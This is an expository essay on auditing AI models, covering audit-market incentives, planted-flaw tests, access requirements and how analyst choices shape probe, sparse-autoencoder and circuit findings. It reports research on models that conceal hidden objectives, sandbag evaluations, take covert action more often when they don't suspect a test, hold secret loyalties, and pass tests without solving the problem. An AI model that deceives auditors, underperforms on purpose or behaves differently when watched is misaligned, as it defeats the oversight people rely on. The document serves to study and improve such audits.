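Several audit firms also say that cheap competitors are driving standards down. Linford & Co, which sells SOC 2 audits, describes a race to the bottom on price. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a November commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. These firms know the market well, but each would benefit if customers or regulators came to distrust cheaper rivals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different interests would be.

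Desai, the head of Schellman, has a similar interest, but also argues that a firm that helped a developer design its safety controls can't be fully objective when it later assesses them. Desai welcomes a new service that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Testing every quarter would address one weakness of an annual report, that the product can change the day after the auditor signs off.

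### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells a compliance platform, of faking much of this process (DeepDelver, 2026). The writer claimed to work for a former client and to have compared notes with others. According to this account, the platform offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and a small group of accounting firms then signed the reports. The writer said their company was first quoted $15,000 but paid $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test included.

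Delve denies the allegations. It says it doesn't write audit reports, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributes the similarities between the reports to standard industry templates. In an April video, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Inc. named three clients that had announced they were moving to competitors.

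None of this proves fraud. Clients may leave to protect their own reputations whether or not the accusations are true, and an anonymous accuser's motives are hard to judge. The leaked reports are better evidence because other people can examine them. Development Corporate, a consultancy, relays a claim that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same standard text, grammatical mistakes included. Templates could explain the matching text, though not conclusions written before the audit. That allegation is more serious, and matching text alone can't prove it.

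The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, has changed how it looks for bad SOC 2 work. Accounting firms in its peer review programme need a review by other accountants every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026, the AICPA warned reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, reviewers should take several files, often about five, and check whether different clients have identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026).

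Gujarat's pollution readings also looked suspicious only when there were many to compare. A single interpretability report stating that the auditor found no hidden objective is similarly hard to challenge. If the same auditor gave ten different models nearly identical reports, a reader could reasonably ask how much it had tailored its work to each one. But the reader would need to see all ten reports, which the White House accord does not ensure.

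IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that used them may be legally liable. That gives customers a reason to read these reports more carefully, but only if they can tell a good one from a bad one.

### What accreditation checks

Buyers who can't judge a penetration tester's skill can ask for an accredited tester. Britain has two main accreditation schemes. CREST, an industry body, assesses firms and sets exams for individual testers. CHECK is the government's scheme, and firms need CHECK approval to test government departments, according to CREST's *A Guide to Penetration Testing* (2024).

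CREST examines a firm's security, procedures, methods and staff before letting it join, and handles complaints from clients. CHECK requires each firm to have at least two qualified testers, including a team leader, and requires testers to have security clearance. When Knowles and colleagues did their interviews, the two schemes differed most in what happened after a test. Government staff reviewed CHECK reports and raised any problems with the tester or the client, but nobody at CREST audited its members' reports, partly because private clients want to keep them confidential.

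Most interviewees thought both schemes had made testing firms more professional. But some clients still couldn't tell accredited firms apart, and one complained that CHECK reports rarely explained the underlying causes of weaknesses. CHECK's yearly audit let each firm submit the two pieces of work that best showed its technical ability, so it showed what a firm could do at its best. By contrast, American inspectors of financial audits choose which files to review.

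Reviewing reports doesn't solve the scope problem either, because a reviewer who sees a thorough report on three systems may not know that the client left out a fourth. The complaints about public bodies narrowing their tests were about CHECK, the stricter scheme.

Accreditation works best where examiners can test the skill directly. British employers increasingly valued the OSCP qualification because candidates have to break into computers in a virtual laboratory, while a better-known American certificate used only multiple-choice questions. An equivalent exam for interpretability auditors would use models with planted flaws. BuggyCart suggests that examiners would have to keep changing the flaws, and that passing would still be weak evidence of how carefully an auditor works for a paying client.

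### Paying for each flaw

A company can also run a bug bounty, in which it invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays only for those it can verify. The company does not have to judge anyone's skill in advance. Unlike an audit firm, the searchers do not depend on the company for their next contract, because they can move to another company's bounty at any time.

Bounties work well for flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm. If someone reports that a login form exposes the customer database, the company can follow the same steps and confirm it within minutes. A claim that some component of a model represents a hidden objective could take weeks to check, and researchers might still disagree. The company would also be judging a claim that would be expensive and embarrassing for it to accept.

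A bounty programme that receives no reports is even harder to interpret than a clean audit report. Suppose a company pays $20,000 for a flaw, and a searcher who spends 100 hours has a one-in-four chance of finding one. The searcher then earns an average of $50 an hour. Once the company has fixed the easy flaws, the chance might fall to one in fifty and the expected pay to $4 an hour, so most searchers will leave. The company then receives no reports because hardly anyone is looking, even though serious flaws may remain. Bounties failed for a similar reason in Bova's model of AI auditing.

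Access is a further obstacle for interpretability. Thousands of strangers can attack a public website without receiving a copy, but they can't examine a model's activations without white-box access. A developer could offer an open bounty on a model whose weights it has already published. For its most valuable models, it would have to choose a few trusted searchers, which brings back the problem of who selects them and what they stand to lose.

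## Tests with planted flaws: what interpretability auditors can find

Rahaman and colleagues built the flaws into BuggyCart themselves, so they could count the ones that six scanners missed. AI researchers run the same kind of test on language models, with auditors who don't know what the planted flaw is. These tests estimate m in the earlier formula, the chance that an audit's method finds a flaw within its scope. They provide little evidence about r, the chance that the auditor reports what it found, because the auditors have no client to please.

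### Two blind tests with human auditors

In 2025, Marks and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, which automatically rates its answers during training, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

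Access seems to have determined whether teams found the planted objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only send the model inputs did not. The successful teams' tools included sparse autoencoders. But someone who can search the training data might find the objective there without looking inside the model, so this comparison can't show how much interpretability helped. A commercial developer may also be less willing to share its training data than Marks and colleagues were.

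In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set auditors a harder task. A model that sandbags does worse on a test than it could, which may lead its developer to underestimate how dangerous it is. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic formed two small teams. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the other team had to work out which ones sandbagged. The other three models had harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, that could make them look suspicious.

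After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Looking inside the models with deception probes worked much better than reading transcripts or trying different prompts. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also reacted to odd habits in sound models, and the auditors struggled to decide which readings to trust. Training the models worked better still, and a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved a sound model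 too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

The test involved only one team of auditors, and their opponents were trying to fool them. This setup resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than a search for an accidental flaw. Taylor and colleagues also point out that ten models, including five from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate how often such methods succeed.

The false alarms affect an auditor's incentives, and the earlier calculations assumed there were none. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden objective, and an auditor flags 6 of those 10 but also 9 of the other 90. Only 6 of the 15 alarms, or 40%, are correct. A developer can reasonably dispute any one of them, and an auditor who wants to keep the client happy has a defensible reason to drop it.

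### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to investigate 56 flawed models. They planted 14 flaws in Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. One flaw was subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

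Each flaw came in four versions. The researchers planted it using either documents that described the behaviour or example conversations that showed it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit the flaw when asked.

In every set-up the agent could chat with the model, and in most it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the flaw and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran every set-up 16 times on each model.

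| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the agent has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
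| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a helper model writes a wide range of prompts, and some of the flawed model's responses reveal the flaw. For example, when the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this flaw.

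White-box tools helped with some models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five, including sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering. On models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

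A tool that turns up good clues doesn't necessarily help an investigation. One model wrote code that passed the tests it was given without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found components related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, agents never used it.

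Sparse autoencoders did better with a model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this flaw in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed components related to regulation and criticism of government. With each of two of the black-box tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between a tool's clues and an agent's conclusions to narrow as agents improve, and much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available. The scoring was also generous, since a real audit report that listed ten possible flaws, nine of them wrong, would be of little use to a retailer deciding whether to install a shopping assistant. Because every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none.

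### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

AuditBench compares tools, but an auditor negotiating with a developer also has to decide what to ask for. In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together: how much of the model's interior the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large a neural network it could train to analyse the results. They did this for three audit tasks and repeated each combination 64 times.

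The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes. With a reasonably large analysing network, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Adding access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them to calculate two averages.

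In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor had to tell the substituted answers from the real ones. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen substituted answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

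Auditors who saw only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries they made or how large their network was. Access to the model's raw score, the number behind each prediction, raised their scores by 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Auditors who saw every layer therefore averaged about 0.7 and still made many mistakes.

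Wirecard's auditor faced the same problem, and so would an auditor that relies on the developer's staff to run its code. Substituted activations may reveal the substitution because they don't match the query. Goyal and colleagues think a developer would find many layers of activations harder to fake than a single answer, but their simulated developer didn't try to fabricate activations.

The third task was to detect lies in the replies of four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the models judged whether statements were true and were sometimes instructed to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

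| Average AUROC for lie detection | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor given activations from one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts alone. Nearly all the benefit of the activations came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer worried about theft could therefore supply the activations from one layer and keep its weights private, which would weaken this kind of audit only slightly. With 3,000 transcripts, making the auditor's network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

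These averages hide differences between models. Auditors who saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and where more transcripts could make up for missing access. An access rule based on tests of one model might therefore suit another badly.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 may also raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging about 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

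The detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With full access and all the data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar type to 0.67 on new types, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from someone who has stated a harmful intent. The detectors did no better than guessing (0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral) on another new type, in which a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gives. More training data usually made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors were learning to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

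For a hidden objective, 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure, because an auditor of the biased shopping assistant has no examples of its particular dishonesty with which to train a detector. The auditor would have to hope that a detector trained on other lies still works.

The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so their exact figures may not carry over to language models. Goyal and colleagues also had labelled answers and every level of access, which a working auditor wouldn't have. They intend their method for researchers to run in advance, so that auditors and developers know which resources are worth arguing over.

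### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted-flaw tests are useful only if planted flaws resemble those that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that how researchers plant a flaw strongly affects whether auditors can find it. ("Model organism" is the field's term for a model with a planted flaw.) They trained each of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small language models in several ways. They adjusted the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often in a model's answers, regardless of method.

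The researchers then tried several interpretability tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models that the researchers had trained directly. The rate fell to 16.3% when a model had picked up the quirk by learning from another model's answers. It was 10.8% when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is the closest of the three to how an accidental flaw might arise. Whether an auditor passes a qualifying exam could therefore depend on how the flaw was planted.

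The tools also generally worked best when the auditor could compare the flawed model with a clean version. The shopping assistant's developer may have no clean version to offer, because the bias could have developed gradually throughout training. The models in these experiments had only about a billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues want others to repeat the work with larger models and more serious flaws.

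Planting a flaw can also damage a model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that some published test models had become worse at ordinary conversation or reasoned in an unnatural style. None of the eleven earlier studies they reviewed had fully checked for a loss of conversational ability. Across 19 models, one simple tool for reading activations worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, so clumsy planting can make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better.

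Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied existing models without planting flaws in them. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, looked for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30.

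An AI agent then read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the target model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. All three tools had helped auditors find planted flaws in earlier work, but none improved the agents' predictions in this test. The result held for two target models and three makes of agent, even after another AI model had spent a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools.

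Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because they look out of place. If a model has a secret word, that word may be active inside the model even when the conversation has nothing to do with it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, where it looks normal. The tools typically described the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. One tool explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

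An auditor of the shopping assistant would have the same difficulty. Components for "consumer group" and "Brand A" would both be active in a conversation that mentions both, whether or not one affected the other. The causal interventions described earlier are meant to reveal such effects, but Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude them because using them would have been too close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations, but they did not test steering or circuit tracing. A hidden objective may also differ from the behaviours they studied, all of which had causes that editing the prompt could reveal.

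Auditors in planted-flaw tests also have different motivations from those in paid audits. AuditBench's agent has instructions to find a planted behaviour, so it keeps looking. A commercial auditor may expect most models to be sound, and often has a deadline and a client who hopes it finds nothing. Two honest auditors may also interpret the same component differently. Success rates from planted-flaw tests are therefore more likely to overstate than understate what a paid audit with the same tools would find.

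### The case for white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the original argument for letting auditors see inside models. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside testers of the leading models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues objected that auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and that their choice of inputs shapes what they find. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, study their causes, and train a model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, code and internal documents.

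Later results support much of this. Predictions alone were useless for detecting substituted answers, and training the models helped Taylor's auditors more than anything else they tried. But internal access added little to the fairness audit, and black-box tools did best in AuditBench. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim it is testing, and even full access may not be enough to find an unfamiliar kind of deception.

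Two other studies show how widely black-box results can vary. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors tested language models that secretly favoured a particular party. Five standard black-box techniques never detected this unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured, even when they knew what triggered it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that an AI auditor using only queries found planted flaws in 96% of its runs on 32 medical models. However, many of the other problems it reported failed a later check, and an auditor has far fewer places to look for a flaw in a model that predicts a clinical outcome than in one that can discuss anything.

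Some newer white-box methods also need a good guess about the flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and watching how it learns. The auditor needs those examples but doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour. The method's rates of false alarms and missed flaws are still unknown.

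### Models that recognise a test

The argument for internal access has grown stronger since 2024 because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well throughout an evaluation and differently once the public uses it, like the biased shopping assistant.

Experimental evidence suggests that this awareness changes behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. Removing passages about possibly being in a test raised the model's rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't edit a model's reasoning, so an outside auditor would need the developer's help to repeat this.

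Written reasoning also misses some cases. When Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos Preview, one of its models, it found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, but the model wrote this down in only 0.8%. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models to warn that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

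Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own evaluators, including activations and the ability to train the model. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it would benefit from this change. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also argues that independent evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

It is less clear how much to trust the 6.5%. If a model never mentions a test, no other method can confirm that it recognised one. Karvonen and colleagues count their own negative result as a reason for doubt, noting that developers use interpretability tools on just this kind of question.

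Auditors can get stronger evidence by suppressing the activations that seem to represent a test and measuring how the model then behaves. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and an earlier model, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Suppression can also change a model's behaviour for unrelated reasons, so an auditor would need to compare the results with those of other changes of the same size. The auditor would also need permission to alter the model's activations as well as read them.

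## How far interpretability findings depend on the analyst's choices

An auditor with permission to read and alter a model's activations still has many decisions to make. To examine the shopping assistant that secretly favours Brand A, it must first pick a tool. If it picks a probe, it must also choose which conversations to use for training and which for testing, which layer to read, and what score counts as a sign of bias. It needs a baseline too, such as a probe trained on scrambled labels. If it uses a sparse autoencoder, someone has to name the components. With any tool, the auditor must decide when to stop looking.

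An auditor can favour its client in any of these decisions without lying. Suppose each reasonable analysis has a 60% chance of exposing a hidden objective. An auditor that runs one analysis and reports the result will find 60% of hidden objectives. Another auditor runs up to three analyses and reports the first reassuring one, each time with a respectable reason for preferring it. This auditor reports a hidden objective only if all three analyses expose it, which happens about 22% of the time (0.6³) if they are independent. If one model in ten has a hidden objective, so do 8% of the models to which this auditor gives clean reports, compared with 4.3% for the first auditor. Analyses of the same model tend to agree, so the real effect would be smaller.

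The same freedom can produce false alarms. If a researcher hoping for a striking discovery runs 20 independent analyses of a sound model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### One probe, two summaries

A developer might use a probe to monitor its model for lies and hire an auditor to check that the probe works. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that would let the auditor conclude either that it works or that it doesn't. One of the probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B came from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

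Researchers train this probe by showing the model true scientific statements, each once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learns to predict from the model's activations which instruction came before the statement.

The analyst also has to choose which layer of the model to probe. Von Klinski and colleagues usually chose the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training examples, which in this case was layer 4. They thought this would put the probe at a disadvantage, so they instead used layer 22, which did best on a separate set of role-play conversations. The probe's original developers had chosen their layer in a similar way.

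Finally, the analyst chooses a test. The researchers had the model play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and collected their false answers. In one test, the true answers came from the model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. In the other, the researchers placed both the true and false answers after the instruction to play the character.

| AUROC (0.5 is guessing) | True answers from the ordinary assistant | Both answers after the character instruction |
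|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 |
| Layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 |

An auditor who chose layer 22 could accurately report that the probe ranks a false answer as more suspicious than a true one 86% of the time on the first test, or that it does slightly worse than guessing on the second. The developer would much prefer the first result.

Both tests are defensible. The first uses answers that the model gave in each role, but the character instruction appears only with false answers, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. The second test removes this clue by pairing the character instruction with true answers that the character would not normally give. It is therefore better evidence of whether the probe detects falsehood, but an auditor who ran only the first test would not have broken any rule.

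The auditor also has to choose a threshold, because AUROC only measures how well the probe ranks answers. If the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.862 catches about 60% of false answers at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true ones. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1%, it catches about 22%. The audit report could emphasize either the 60% detection rate or the 1% false-positive rate.

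Analysts can even choose the sign of a score. Another probe in the comparison uses the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" in reply to "Are you being deceptive?" Its developers had set the direction by experiment, and it was the opposite of what most people would expect. Reversing it would raise the probe's score on the first test from 0.196 to 0.804, but lower its score on the second from 0.655 to 0.345, which is worse than guessing.

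Von Klinski and colleagues then investigated what the probes were detecting. In one test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe from the table scored 0.170, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise obedience. They trained a new probe on examples in which truth and obedience conflict, and it scored at least 0.976 on both character tests. They expect other misleading clues to remain. On another model, Gemma 4, one older probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such clues but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character instruction.

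### Which choices matter most

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of such choices by training 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B. The probes differed in the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts in the training examples, and the layer and tokens they read. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 on Gemma, so they could have missed a gap like the one between layers 4 and 22 in von Klinski's results.

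Scores also depended heavily on the choice of test data. A probe trained with the standard instructions scored 0.984 on one set of deceptive conversations and 0.374 on another. An auditor who tested the probe on only one of these sets would judge it excellent or useless depending on which set they used.

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much a probe appears to improve if the analyst picks it after seeing the results. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689. The best single probe, picked in advance on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset afterwards raised the average to 0.797.

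Some of that last gain is real, because different probes suit different kinds of deception. When the researchers picked the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, that probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They label 0.797 as a ceiling found in hindsight. An auditor that left out that label would mislead readers about how well the probe would work on a new kind of lie.

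A result can also be misleading even if it holds across layers and topics. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie probe for a small language model that scored at least 0.965 at every layer, even on lies about subjects missing from its training data. But the lies all had the same format, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned to recognise that format instead of deception.

### Components and their labels

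A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers, so two runs on the same model and data can produce different lists of components. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the overlap between runs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each component from one run with its closest counterpart in another, and counted the two as the same if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Two runs shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 components on a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% of their 131,000 components on the larger Llama 3 8B.

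The share of components found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's components still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings. One run produced a component for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in another run responded to short groups of letters inside longer words.

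An auditor of the shopping assistant might therefore find a "promoting Brand A" component in one run and miss it in the next. If it trained only one autoencoder, it could honestly report that no such component appeared. How much the components overlap between runs depends partly on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older type called ReLU than with TopK, the type they used for their main results. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders had reported that more than 90% of components matched. Longer training also increased the overlap, and adding more components reduced it.

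A component with a convincing label may not reflect anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ordinary language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. For each autoencoder, another language model described 100 components, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted words activated them. A good score on this test is supposed to mean that the description fits.

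In many cases, particularly with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. A random network hasn't learned anything, including a hidden objective, but it still responds consistently to particular words, which is enough for a component's description to score well. Descriptions scored near chance only in a control that replaced the words' usual input vectors with new random noise each time.

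Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activate a component, and this second measure did separate trained models from random ones. Components from random models mostly responded to one word or a few. Those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues don't conclude, then, that autoencoders find nothing real. But an auditor that reported only the first measure would have no evidence that its components reflect training.

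How well a label scores also depends on the text used to check it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), descriptions scored significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on a mixture that included the passages where each component was most active, though they still beat the baselines. A component labelled "laptop prices" on the basis of its ten strongest passages might respond to something else in a thousand weaker ones.

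*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) extended this criticism to other common measures. It compared normal autoencoders with versions in which random numbers fixed or restricted part of the network. These versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their components, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of whether editing components changes the model's output in the intended way, they scored 0.73 and normal autoencoders scored 0.72.

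One of the restricted versions only had to keep its directions at a similarity of 0.8 or more to their random starting points, which left it considerable room to learn. A good score from this version is therefore weaker evidence against the method than a good score from a fully random set of directions. But the researchers also ran a test with a known answer, using artificial activations they built from 3,200 directions of their own. In the more realistic form of this test, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43% of the directions.

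### Several explanations for one network

Circuit tracing is meant to give a full explanation instead of a label. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one such explanation exists. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true, or checking separately for each of the two combinations that make XOR true.

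The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit inside it, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They could interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps in an average of 535.8 different ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for neurons that might carry them out. Both procedures fitted, in a total of 159 different ways. Each fit passed a causal test in which altering the relevant neurons changed the output exactly as the procedure predicted.

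As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Nobody can make such a count for a large language model, and the researchers acknowledge that the problem could be different there.

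They also consider the reply that this may not matter, because an explanation can be useful without being the only one. For XOR, every valid explanation predicts the same outputs. But an auditor can test only a tiny share of a language model's possible inputs, and explanations that make the same predictions for the tested inputs may differ on others. Suppose every test conversation with the shopping assistant mentions a consumer group and is unusually formal. "The bias switches off for consumer groups" and "the bias switches off for formal customers" would fit equally well, but they predict different treatment for an ordinary customer who writes formally.

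Researchers have disagreed about how the same kind of network works. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied small networks that had learned to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. They concluded that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and concluded instead that neurons sort permutations into sets, such as all those that put item 5 first, and that the network works out the answer from these sets. They thought most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts, and they couldn't replicate the rest.

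Stander and colleagues backed their account with causal tests on 128 networks. For example, under their account, reversing the sign of one input's contribution should ruin the calculation, but reversing both should not. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed one and stayed at 100% when they reversed both.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both earlier accounts were partly right, because each team had noticed a real property of individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. They also repeated Stander's causal tests on a network that the theory of sets could not explain and got similar results, so passing those tests was only weak evidence for the theory.

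Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test. If an explanation is complete, a computer program should be able to use it to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. A program using their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. A program using the explanation based on sets guaranteed nothing, though they caution that their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic. They say they understand only about half of the networks, even though each has a single hidden layer and does one well-understood mathematical task.

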